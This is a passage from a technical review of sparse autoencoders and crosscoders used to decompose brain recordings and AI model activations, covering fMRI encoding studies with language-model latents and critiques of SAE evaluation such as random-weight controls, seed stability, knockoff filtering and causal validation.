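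These problems would be hardest to avoid in recordings without any stimulus. BrainLM is a foundation model trained on fMRI scans of people at rest, and an anonymous team has released an SAE for its final layer. According to the release notes, *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, the SAE expands 512 values into 4,096 latents, with 32 active on average. Of the latents, 3,781 are ever active, and the reconstruction leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained.

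The team built the SAE to break down BrainLM's prediction of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They trained it on 499,000 vectors, but these came from only 656 people with one intelligence score each, so the sample size for a latent that is supposed to track intelligence is 656. The release notes do not label any latents, but the team kept another 280 people out of the SAE's training, which allows a fair test of any label. A convincing label would have to hold up in those 280 people after the researchers accounted for age and head movement in the scanner. Head movement can differ between people and alter fMRI signals throughout the brain.

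## Features of AI models used to explain brain responses

The SAEs for the mouse and EEG models decomposed networks trained on brain recordings. Researchers can also train a dictionary on the activations of an AI model that has never processed brain recordings, then use the dictionary's latents to predict how voxels respond to stories or photographs that the model also processes. In studies of language, these latents predict voxel responses about as well as the model's original activations do, and they are easier to label. But the labels describe the AI model, and a latent can predict a voxel's response only because two properties of the stimuli tend to occur together. A crosscoder addresses part of this problem by learning one dictionary from brain responses and model activations together.

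### Why the weights on a dense embedding are hard to read

A standard encoding model predicts a voxel's response y as

y = w · x + constant

where x is the AI model's vector for the current stretch of text, called an embedding, and w has one weight for each entry. The embedding is dense, meaning that nearly all its entries are non-zero. The fitted weights may predict new responses well and still tell a researcher little about the voxel.

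One reason is that the entries are arbitrary axes. As with the latents in sparse component analysis, x and w can rotate together without changing any prediction, so the weight on a single entry has no meaning of its own. A researcher can instead check how closely w aligns with the direction of a known feature, such as "number", but this works well only if the directions of different features don't overlap.

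*Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) presents a method designed to deal with the overlap between features that superposition causes. When features outnumber dimensions, different combinations of features produce the same weights. In the earlier example, features A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, so their directions add up to zero. If the three features occur independently, a voxel that A excites gets the same weights as a voxel that B and C suppress equally. But a passage containing only B would leave the first voxel's response unchanged and lower the second's.

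A sparse dictionary gives A, B and C one latent each, so the two voxels get different weights. This requires the ReLU step, because without it the latents would be weighted sums of the two original entries and would give a linear encoding model no new information.

If a dictionary has 16,000 latents and an experiment has a few thousand scans, many sets of weights fit equally well, and which set is chosen depends on the regression method. The latents themselves also depend on the algorithm that learns them. Klindt and colleagues explain that finding the best sparse code is computationally hard, and that many different codes look optimal when compared only with similar ones.

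### Time, space and number in stories

Zeng and Gallant converted word embeddings into a sparse, non-negative code with 1,000 latents, which they call concept atoms. They used the atoms to predict fMRI responses in people listening to stories. The sparse model predicted the responses as well as conventional dense models, and the researchers could read a voxel's preferences directly from its weights. This let them separate overlapping maps of time, space and number in the cortex, and compare the maps of many other concepts.

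Time, space and number are a demanding test because language often mixes them. "Long" can describe a road or a meeting, and "a two-hour drive" involves all three. A dense embedding may represent such words along similar directions, which would make the three maps look more alike than they are.

The two kinds of model predicted equally well, so the sparse code lost nothing that the regression could use. The result also gives no reason to prefer the sparse axes as a description of the brain data. The case for them is that people can interpret them, together with the assumption that the brain's organisation is similarly concept-like.

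### Difficulty and content in 200 sentences

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) replaced word embeddings with a language model's internal activity, which changes with context. The study used two existing SAEs for one 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. One has about 16,400 latents. The other is a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents arranged in nested groups. Its first 128 latents have to give a rough reconstruction on their own, and each later group reduces the remaining error. The early latents therefore tend to capture general properties of the text, and the later ones finer details.

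The brain data came from eight people who heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla scanner (many research scanners use 3 tesla). For each voxel, Lepori and colleagues used lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero, to choose a few latents. This step selected 18 Matryoshka latents per voxel on average. They then refitted the weights with ridge regression, which keeps weights small, and tested the result on held-out sentences.

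Every model also included surprisal as a predictor, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model assigned to each token, averaged over the sentence. Sentences full of unexpected words have high surprisal and are usually harder to process. Without this predictor, a latent for legal vocabulary, for example, might appear to explain a voxel's response when the voxel is only responding to the difficulty of the sentences.

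An earlier analysis of the same recordings had found two main components in the responses, one reflecting how hard a sentence was to process and the other how abstract its meaning was. Lepori and colleagues took the 20 voxels per person that best represented each end of each component. For voxels that responded more strongly to hard sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as any set of latents. For voxels that responded more strongly to abstract or concrete sentences, adding latents clearly improved predictions. The Matryoshka latents did about as well as the dense activations, and the other SAE's latents did somewhat worse. On voxels from the brain's language areas, the SAE latents also outperformed several earlier interpretable predictors, including Zeng and Gallant's atoms.

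The selected latents were mostly consistent with the earlier account. A latent for descriptions of scenery had a negative weight in 156 of the 160 abstract voxels, and a latent for emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144. A latent for public figures involved in events lowered the predicted response of abstract voxels but did not reliably help to predict concrete ones, an asymmetry that a single component could not represent.

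These counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers had chosen voxels that followed the same component, and all eight people heard the same sentences. If scenery happened to correlate with another property in those 200 sentences, the scenery latent would be selected for nearly every voxel in every person.

Lepori and colleagues checked reliability by repeating the analysis on each half of the sentences. The number of abstract voxels that used each latent had a correlation of 0.87 between the halves. For individual voxels, the two sets of latents overlapped by an average of only 0.24 for abstract voxels and 0.19 for concrete ones. Two lists of 18 latents with seven in common would have an overlap of 0.24. The labels are therefore fairly dependable for a population of similar voxels but much less so for a single voxel, at least with 100 sentences.

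The encoding models used 828 different latents across five regions of the left-hemisphere language network. Adding latents to surprisal significantly improved predictions in the temporal regions but not in the middle frontal gyrus. Two further datasets, one of people reading 1,000 sentences and one of people listening to stories, showed the same difference. Latents that predicted voxels in one region predicted voxels in the others almost as well, with an average score of 0.51 within regions and 0.50 between them.

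Encoding models limited to the first 128 Matryoshka latents predicted brain responses better than models that could choose from all the other latents. Lepori and colleagues conclude that brain responses correspond to the language model's general features rather than its fine-grained ones.

The experiment may favour this result. The researchers acknowledge that fMRI may be too coarse to capture fine distinctions. Only 24% of the last 24,576 latents were active in any of the 200 sentences, compared with 95% of the first 128. They point out that each group still had roughly 40 to 50 latents active in at least 50 sentences, so rarity cannot fully explain the result. But with about 160 training sentences, a search through tens of thousands of latents will also pick more by chance than a search through 128.

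If the general latents account for most of the prediction, that would explain why the SAE did not beat the dense activations. A layer with 2,304 dimensions has room for 128 perpendicular directions, so superposition need not hide these features from a linear model. The encoding models would then make little use of the overcomplete part of the dictionary.

### Voxels tuned to people

Some voxels responded reliably to the sentences but followed neither component. Lepori and colleagues called these ghost voxels and selected 20 from each person. To look for groups among them, they took the latents that predicted one voxel, kept the sign of each weight, and tested how well the same latents predicted every other voxel. Most ghost voxels were hard to predict, but 32 formed a cluster that shared ten latents, including ones for relationships and emotions, people taking action, and possessive pronouns.

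The researchers then looked for the same profile in 1,490 more ghost voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere. The ten latents predicted 275 of these well. In the five people who had more than a few matching voxels, 178 voxels had the expected sign on at least seven of the ten weights. Of these, 80% were in the left temporoparietal junction, a region earlier studies have linked to reasoning about other people's thoughts. Of the 86 voxels that the latents predicted well but with different signs, 23% were in that region.

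This is the study's best evidence that latents can lead to something new, because the search did not use the voxels' locations. However, the relevant sample is five people rather than 178 voxels. Lepori and colleagues did not run a separate task to locate the mind-reasoning region in each participant, so they describe the link to that region as suggestive. The sentences also don't show which aspect of "people" matters, because sentences about relationships tend to contain pronouns and informal language too. An experimenter would have to vary these features separately to find out.

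### Maps of meaning from labelled latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) sorted thousands of latents into categories, rather than labelling them one voxel at a time, and compared how well each category predicted responses in different parts of the cortex. They trained SAEs on every fourth layer of two language models, using 16,384 latents for GPT-2 XL and 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 50 active at a time. The fMRI data came from the public LeBel dataset, in which eight people each listened to about six hours of stories.

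GPT-4 sorted the latents into five types: semantic, syntactic, lexical, related to the model's predictions, and other. Two graduate students checked 500 latents per layer and relabelled 11% of those that GPT-4 had classed as semantic. The table shows how well different predictors performed for GPT-2 XL, mostly at layer 24.

| Predictors | Average correlation with voxel responses |
|---|---|
| Original activations, best layers | 0.310 |
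| All latents | 0.304 |
| Semantic latents | 0.285 |
| PCA components | 0.251 |
| Random latents with the same total variance | 0.213 |
| Random latents, same number | 0.198 |
| Ratings of individual words | 0.194 |
| All non-semantic latents | 0.189 |
| Syntactic latents | 0.127 |

Semantic latents account for most of what the model can predict, which agrees with earlier work that did not use SAEs. The non-semantic latents still reached 0.189, partly because grammar, word choice and meaning vary together in a story. Semantic latents also improved predictions of how long 181 other people took to read words in different texts, after the analysis controlled for word length, frequency and surprisal. Random non-semantic latents did not significantly improve these predictions.

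For the main test, Guo and colleagues divided the semantic latents into five groups (concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places) and paired each group with each of five brain regions, giving 25 combinations. Before looking at the SAE results, they used earlier brain-mapping research to predict that ten of these would show a strong link. Seven combinations were significant after correction for multiple tests, and six of those were among the ten predicted. The probability of at least six of the seven being among the predicted ten by chance is 0.007.

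The result is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution. Guo and colleagues name eight combinations as fitting the predictions, so at least two of them must have failed the correction. The correlations for all eight lie between 0.119 and 0.141, a narrow range for a map. Guo and colleagues also found that ratings of individual words reproduced the predicted pattern poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.72 for the latents. However, the ratings covered concreteness, emotion and sociality but not places or events, so two of the five groups had no direct measure.

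The predictions are also less independent of the data than they appear. Guo and colleagues took them from three research programmes and counted a combination as predicted if at least two agreed. Alexander Huth co-authored the LeBel dataset and the main papers of two of those programmes, which both used natural language. If passages about places tend to share some other property in natural stories, the older maps and the new latents could both reflect that property.

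### Latents from vision models

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, tried a simpler approach without regression. They trained SAEs on every layer of six vision models, compared each latent with each voxel across thousands of photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, and assigned each voxel its most similar latent. The latents that best matched brain areas for faces, bodies, scenes, words and food were most active for pictures of those things.

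The highest similarity was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, but the average over voxels was 0.24. For standardized responses, this similarity equals the correlation, so the average voxel shared about 6% of its variance with its best latent. Chance cannot explain the 0.24 average, because even the best match among a million unrelated latents would reach only about 0.05 over 9,000 images.

Sparsity's contribution is less clear. Mao and colleagues compared the latents' values before the ReLU, when each is still a weighted sum of the model's original activations. The SAE therefore supplied a list of candidate directions rather than a sparse code. Running the same search over the model's raw units or random directions would show how good that list is.

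Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) tested superposition more directly in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. Like Liu and colleagues, they argue that two networks can look different because they mix the same features differently. For example, if a unit in one network responds only to feature A and a unit in the other responds equally to A, B and C, the units correlate at 1/√3, or 0.58, even though both networks contain A. If an ideal method first recovered the features in both networks, A in one would correlate at 1 with A in the other.

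In pairs of networks trained with different random starting values but otherwise identical, sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents from the deepest layers tested matched between the two networks better than the original units did. In an intermediate layer of ResNet50, the latents matched less well than the units, perhaps because the features there were already fairly separate and the SAE mainly added errors.

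Longon and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to predict voxel responses in high-level visual areas of the four participants who completed the Natural Scenes Dataset experiment. They did not train SAEs on the voxels themselves because they considered fMRI data too limited for reliable SAEs, although BrainExplore later trained SAEs on scans from the same dataset. For the first participant, latents from ResNet50 improved prediction by 13.9% and those from a vision transformer by 3.5%. The other three participants showed similar patterns.

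Superposition would produce such a gain. In the example with A, B and C, no linear model of the two dense entries can describe a voxel that responds only to A, but a linear model of the three latents can. However, there are more latents than original units, and the latents are a nonlinear function of those units. Both properties could improve a regression even if the latents don't correspond to features. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE may be constructing new representations instead of undoing superposition. When comparing networks, they used SAEs with random weights to control for the larger number of latents. Gains in predicting brain responses need the same control.

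### Latents that predict a voxel for the wrong reason

Two of the most widely selected latents in the sentence experiment, which are active on the first token of any text, illustrate the main weakness of this design. Lepori and colleagues averaged each latent over the sentence, so its value depended on the number of tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, but Gemma splits rare words into several tokens, so the averages reflected how many rare words a sentence contained. The latents could therefore predict voxels throughout the language network without any part of the brain representing whether a token comes first.

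Lepori and colleagues could spot this because the latents' behaviour was simple. Wrong labels are harder to spot when they are more plausible. Suppose a voxel responds only to pronouns, and emotional content correlates with pronouns at 0.7 across the sentences. An emotion latent will correlate with the voxel's noise-free response at about 0.7. If the dictionary has no clean latent for pronouns, the regression will select the emotion latent. Testing on held-out sentences does not reveal the mistake if those sentences contain the same correlation.

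The results are better evidence about what information a region's response carries, for example whether it reflects difficulty or content, than about the units of the brain's code. Even a correctly labeled latent need not be such a unit, because the encoding model describes a typical voxel as a sum of 18 latents, and dense activations predict the same voxels equally well.

As with the edited photographs, a researcher could test the labels with pairs of sentences that differ in one latent but match in surprisal, pronouns and length. Lepori and colleagues suggest a related experiment, designing sentences to drive a chosen group of voxels.

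### A dictionary for the brain and the model together

A crosscoder is an SAE that encodes several sets of activations together into one set of latents and has a separate decoder for each source. Interpretability researchers developed it to compare layers or AI models. *クロスコーダーを用いた脳と言語モデルにおける内部表現の特徴量比較* (Aoki, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese conference paper from Waseda University, used one to compare a language model with a brain.

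If x is the brain response at one moment and u is the language model's activity for the words just heard, their Brain-LM crosscoder computes

z = TopK(Bᵀx + Mᵀu + c)

x̂ = Bz

û = Mz

Each latent has two patterns, a column of B across voxels and a column of M across the language model's dimensions. Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors, plus a small term that discourages latents from never becoming active. To compare the two patterns of a latent, Aoki and colleagues calculate

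r = (length of brain pattern − length of model pattern) / (the larger of the two)

A latent counts as shared if r is between −0.2 and 0.2, stronger in the brain if r is above 0.5, and stronger in the model if r is below −0.5. At r = 0.8, for example, the model's pattern is one-fifth as long as the brain's.

They trained the crosscoder on the LeBel participant with the best data, using 58 stories, and tested it on 17 others. The language model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because the blood response is slow, they averaged the model's activity from two, four, six and eight seconds before each scan. The crosscoder had 1,024 latents with 64 active at a time. This is fewer latents than the 4,096 dimensions of the language model's layer, so the dictionary was not overcomplete. They gave three latents as examples:

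| Score r | Group | Passages that activate the latent most |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | Shared | Places and scenes |
| 0.80 | Stronger in the brain | Negative emotions, such as depression and a wish for revenge |
| −0.67 | Stronger in the model | Colloquial phrases, hesitations and self-corrections |

The place latent had large weights in two areas at the back of the brain that help process scenes, which supports its label. The negative-emotion latent had large weights in parts of the prefrontal cortex and near the retrosplenial cortex, both of which earlier studies have linked to emotion. Aoki and colleagues suggest that colloquial speech stands out in the model because language models learn mostly from written text.

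The joint dictionary partly answers the objection to encoding models, because the brain data influence which latents exist. A pattern in the brain can get its own latent even if the language model has nothing like it, whereas an ordinary encoding model can use only the language model's features. To test whether shared latents would appear regardless of the data, Aoki and colleagues shuffled the brain responses in time, so that the brain and the model were no longer responding to the same words. The proportion of latents that were shared fell from 24% to 4%.

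Shuffling also destroys any link between brain and model activity that depends on a third property of the stories. A narrator might speak more slowly when describing a place, and the brain pattern might follow the pace while the model pattern follows the words. The TopK rule favors merging two such patterns, because a single latent takes up only one of the 64 available places, while separate latents take up two. A stricter control would keep the timing intact and replace the language model's activity with measurements of loudness and speaking rate. If the crosscoder still found almost as many shared latents, they would be weak evidence that the brain patterns reflect meaning.

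The "stronger in the brain" group also includes more than neural features. Many of its latents had no clear interpretation, and the weights of one formed stripes across the cortex, a known artefact of the type of fMRI scan used. A feature's presence in this group doesn't mean that language models lack it. Gemma has a latent for emotions that helped to predict brain responses in the sentence experiment, and Guo and colleagues found emotion latents in GPT-2 XL. Llama may represent negative emotion across several latents, or the eight-second average may blur it.

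The crosscoder reconstructed the test responses with an average correlation of 0.44 across voxels, compared with about 0.1 for earlier encoding models on similar data. Aoki and colleagues think this suggests that the brain responses contain features the language model cannot explain. But the crosscoder receives the brain response as input, so it can copy scanner noise and head movement as well as neural activity. An encoding model has to predict the response from the words alone. For a fair comparison, researchers could give the trained crosscoder only the language model's activity for a new story and measure how well the shared latents predict the brain response, first in this participant and then in the other seven.

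## Whether results in brains validate the methods for interpreting AI

Researchers who train an SAE on a language model have no list of the model's true features to check the SAE's features against. Results from brains could help, because if the same kind of method also finds real structure in a brain, its findings in AI models seem less likely to be artefacts. This argument is weaker if a method can often pass the same checks without finding real structure. Experiments on AI models in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this happens often with the most common checks.

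### Brains as independent test systems

To support the comparison between brains and AI, Klindt and colleagues list resemblances between them. Image models and the visual cortex both contain units that respond to a spot with a contrasting surround, to colour contrasts and to oriented edges, and later layers combine edges into curves. Klindt and colleagues suggest that neuroscience and AI interpretability may together uncover coding principles common to all neural networks. The reasoning is that if very different systems develop the same features, those features probably reflect the world or the task rather than a quirk of one network or method.

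Ba, writing for Harvard's Kempner Institute with contributions from two other developers of DUNL, describes interpretability as a challenge that brains and AI share. Ba says the work on DUNL came before SAEs became popular for language models, so researchers in two fields reached similar methods by different routes. Writers on AI safety forums are more optimistic. They expect tools that find features in artificial networks to carry over directly to biological ones, and they see the limited information in each recording as the main obstacle.

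These arguments are mostly about transfer, the idea that a tool from one field may be useful in the other. But to validate the methods, the brain has to provide a check that AI models lack. The best candidate is a brain area where neuroscientists already know what the neurons respond to. Liu and colleagues point out that the tuning of neurons, from V1 cells to face cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species. A good decomposition of V1 activity should therefore contain latents for orientation, and researchers can check whether it does.

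However, Liu and colleagues mention this similarity as a possible objection to their own assumptions about superposition, because it suggests that some prominent features reliably get their own neurons. Neuroscientists discovered many of these features by recording one neuron at a time, whereas SAEs are meant to find features that can't be seen in single neurons. The areas where an SAE's results can best be checked against known features are therefore likely to be the ones where an SAE is least necessary, which makes recovering orientation in V1 an easy test.

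Convergence is also limited as evidence because the image models and the visual cortex are not fully independent. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard account of the visual cortex inspired the design of the models they studied. Both systems also respond to pictures of the same visual world, so groupings common in those pictures could produce similar latents in both.

In other respects, brains and AI models may be too different for a method's success on one to validate it for the other. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives examples of AI models that solve problems in unfamiliar ways. Some image models recognise elephants more by the texture of their skin than by their shape. A small transformer learned to do modular addition with Fourier transforms, where a person would carry digits. A method could work well on a brain and still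 miss such features in an AI model.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of test matters. Call a method sound if its latents match features that the system really uses, and suppose that a given method is equally likely to be sound or unsound. The test is whether the images that activate a latent most have an obvious theme. If sound methods pass 90% of the time and unsound ones 80%, then out of 100 methods of each kind, 90 sound and 80 unsound ones pass. The probability that a method is sound after a pass is

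90 / (90 + 80) = 53%

so the result has barely changed anything. The table compares this with two other tests. All the pass rates are invented for illustration.

| Test | Sound methods that pass | Unsound methods that pass | Probability of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theme in the top images | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Recovery from a small, noisy recording | 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
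| Test with a strong control | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |

The second row shows why a failure in a brain recording is only weak evidence against a method. Noise and a shortage of data make most sound methods fail too, so the probability that the method is sound falls only from 50% to 47%. The recordings discussed earlier, with about a hundred neurons and a thousand trials, probably belong in this row for any large dictionary.

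Passing a weak test repeatedly raises the probability only slowly. Five independent passes on the first test would raise it to 64%. Real studies are less independent, because they often use the same images, datasets or kind of automatic labelling.

Evidence from brains weakens further when it is applied to AI. Suppose a method passes the strong test in a brain, raising the probability that it is sound for brains to 82%, and that 70% of methods that are sound for brains are also sound for language models, compared with 40% of methods that are not. The probability that the method is sound for language models then rises from 55% to 65%. This is useful evidence, but a direct test on a language model could provide much more.

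### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

A famous neuroscience study showed how weak tests can mislead. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with AI research, where SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

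*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* examined the problem in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on several versions with random weights. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

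They scored 100 latents from each SAE. A language model first wrote a description of each latent from example texts. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other texts were marked correctly. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively poorly.

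The structure of language could explain much of this. Suppose that the input to a network is x = Dz, where z is sparse. A layer with random weights W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths in z have not changed, so the output is still a sparse sum of patterns, with WD as the new dictionary. An SAE may be able to recover those strengths even though the layer has learned nothing. Similarly, if the photographs in an experiment are sparse combinations of objects and textures, any system that roughly preserves those combinations could yield interpretable latents, even a brain area that does not use those categories. In further simulations, small random networks made their inputs look sparser, so the data may not be the only cause of the apparent sparsity.

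The result started an argument about what it implied for SAEs. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, defenders of SAEs blamed the scoring method. Latents that respond to a single word are the easiest to describe and predict, and random networks produce many of them. One commenter noted that all three random-network latents they saw in the paper's appendix were of this type. They also described a latent that tracks position in the text and argued that an SAE would not find it in a random network.

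The commenter also pointed out that the AI company Anthropic ran a similar control on a one-layer model in 2023. The random version gave latents for single words such as "file" and "nature", but Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of most of the others. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of words alone.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics* supports part of this defence. It measured how many different words activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features would be expected to. In the random models, they still responded to only one or a few words. The paper argues that a high average score cannot show that SAEs learn something from training, but it does not claim that they learn nothing.

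This measure of abstractness has no direct equivalent for brains because, as *Beyond Black Boxes* notes, neural recordings have no fixed vocabulary of tokens. For visual areas, researchers could instead test whether a latent keeps its preference when they change an object's colour, texture and background. If it did, the latent would be harder to attribute to simple properties of the photographs.

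Games may offer a better test for both AI models and brains. Ba proposes games and puzzles because they have objective rules but allow different strategies. Earlier work cited in *Automated Interpretability Metrics* found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse the way rare words are, so an SAE that finds it is less likely to be copying it from the input. An animal that had learned a simple game could provide a similar test, although researchers could not compare its brain with an untrained copy.

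### Dictionaries that start random and stay close to random

Another way to produce a weak method on purpose is to limit what the SAE can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did this for Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents trained on 500 million tokens of text. One baseline fixed the latents' patterns at random values, and another fixed the encoder's weights. The mildest baseline let the patterns change during training but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

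This mildest baseline nearly matched ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the SAEs, and its average score for automatic descriptions was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did as well as the SAEs on an editing test, where the goal is to change one fact about a subject without changing others. For example, after an edit the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

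But the mildest baseline is less random than it sounds. A pattern with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular, with a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise a latent's similarity to a useful feature from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

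The stricter baselines did worse on most tests. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored around 0.6 for editing, where ordinary SAEs scored about 0.73. Only about 30% of the latents with a random encoder had description scores above 0.7. The exception was a test of how well a single latent can identify a concept such as sentiment or programming language, where random and learned patterns both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

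The paper presents these results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. The editing and reconstruction tests can detect fully random parts, but the search for one matching latent often cannot. BrainExplore's main score relies on the same kind of search, looking through thousands of patterns for the best match to each concept. Testing it with fixed random patterns would take little work.

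Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. The audit measured how much scores varied when the same SAE was tested again, whether they matched known answers in synthetic data, and whether they distinguished SAEs at different stages of training. Two of the metrics failed more than one of these checks, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that a low score for an automatic description may mean either that the latent is hard to interpret or that the language model described it poorly.

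### Whether another training run finds the same latents

An SAE starts from random weights set by a seed, so researchers can retrain it with a different seed and see which latents return. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose did this with SAEs of about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the latents appeared across seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

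Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. Many latents had a match in nearly every other SAE, a smaller group had a match in almost none, and few fell in between.

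Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. Removing the stable latents worsened both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones. The unstable latents mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and similar surface details.

Although the individual patterns of unstable latents changed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the activity space each time, so they were not pure noise. This resembles the earlier example of two features rotated by 45 degrees, in which several sets of axes describe the same plane. A researcher could then trust a claim that a region of this space carries certain information, but not the label on an individual latent.

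Brain studies could use the same filter. Wasserman and colleagues pooled several runs for BrainExplore, which increases the number of concepts found but also keeps latents that appear in only one run. The NMF analysis by van Dyck and colleagues kept only dimensions that recurred across participants. Neural recordings are smaller and noisier than the datasets for GPT-2, so seed dependence may well be worse in brain data.

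Stability is only a minimum requirement. A striped scanner artefact would probably reappear in every training run, as would a latent that reflects a common theme in the photographs. Training on different halves of the data, or on different people, would rule out more of these errors than changing the random seed.

### Controlling false discoveries

When researchers compare thousands of latents with a label, some will match by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. The method gives every latent an artificial counterpart that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. A classifier receives both sets, and each latent gets the score

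W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its counterpart|

A useless latent is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the highest acceptable rate of false discoveries.

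Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents from an SAE for Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 latents. The inequality holds only if at most 11 latents scored at or below −t. On average, no more than 10% of the selected latents should be false discoveries, or about 13 here.

The guarantee assumes that the artificial latents have the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which poorly describes latents that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but the method only limits false discoveries, so some of the rejected latents may be informative but too weak to pass, or may repeat information that other latents carry.

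The knockoff method tests whether a latent predicts a label, not whether the network uses that latent. For example, a latent for the word "terrible" would help predict sentiment even in a random network. Knockoffs would make lists of brain latents more reliable, particularly when researchers search for links with many stimuli or behaviours, but they would not separate features of the brain from features of the stimuli.

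### Latents that match a feature but have no effect

Neuroscientists have long had to distinguish information a system contains from information it uses. In human vision, for instance, researchers can decode an object's category from many areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI researchers should draw the same distinction.

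Interventions can mislead as well. A zebra finch stops singing normally if researchers suddenly silence a particular song area, but birds with permanent damage to the same area recover. The sudden silencing probably disturbs other circuits that depend on the area. Similarly, after researchers remove one attention head from a language model, later parts of the network may partly compensate. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend predicting what an intervention should change, when it should do so, and what it should leave unchanged.

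These experiments are far easier in AI models, which Sharkey and colleagues say allow a level of access and control that biological systems do not. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used a simulated network to check whether latents that match a feature also respond to it. The network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal counted a feature as recovered if a latent's pattern had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

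In a well-trained SAE, the latents matched to two of the 22 features never became active when the feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, this was true of 17 of the 22. Some of these latents failed even though their similarity to the matched feature was almost exactly 1.

Features that point in opposite directions explain some of these cases. Suppose "hot" has the pattern (1, 0) and "cold" has the pattern (−1, 0). If the similarity score ignores sign, a latent with the pattern (1, 0) matches both perfectly, but ReLU lets it respond only to "hot". Removing the latent has no effect on "cold", but pushing the network's activity backwards along the same pattern produces "cold". Bal found five such pairs, in which a latent was useless for detecting a feature but effective for controlling it. Keeping the sign in the score would remove these false matches, so this part of the result is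 a stronger criticism of the score than of SAEs.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts written by hand. Only seven had a close match, and one of these matches had no causal effect. With only seven matches, the true rate of close matches without a causal effect could be anywhere from below 1% to almost 60%. The more worrying result may be that a few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. A search for the latent closest to a concept always returns one, even when the match is poor.

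### What the brain studies have checked

The table compares the main studies on the points above. A control counts if it shows what the method produces when the structure of interest is absent or random.

| Study | What it decomposed | Main baselines | Known answers | Random or shuffled control | Repeats | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | Neuron and voxel responses | Single neurons or voxels | None for most clusters | Untrained image model only | Across people and scan sessions | None |
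| Tolooshams and colleagues | Spikes and calcium signals | PCA, NMF, LFADS, regression | Whisker movements, simulations | Fibre without a brain signal | Subsets of the data | None |
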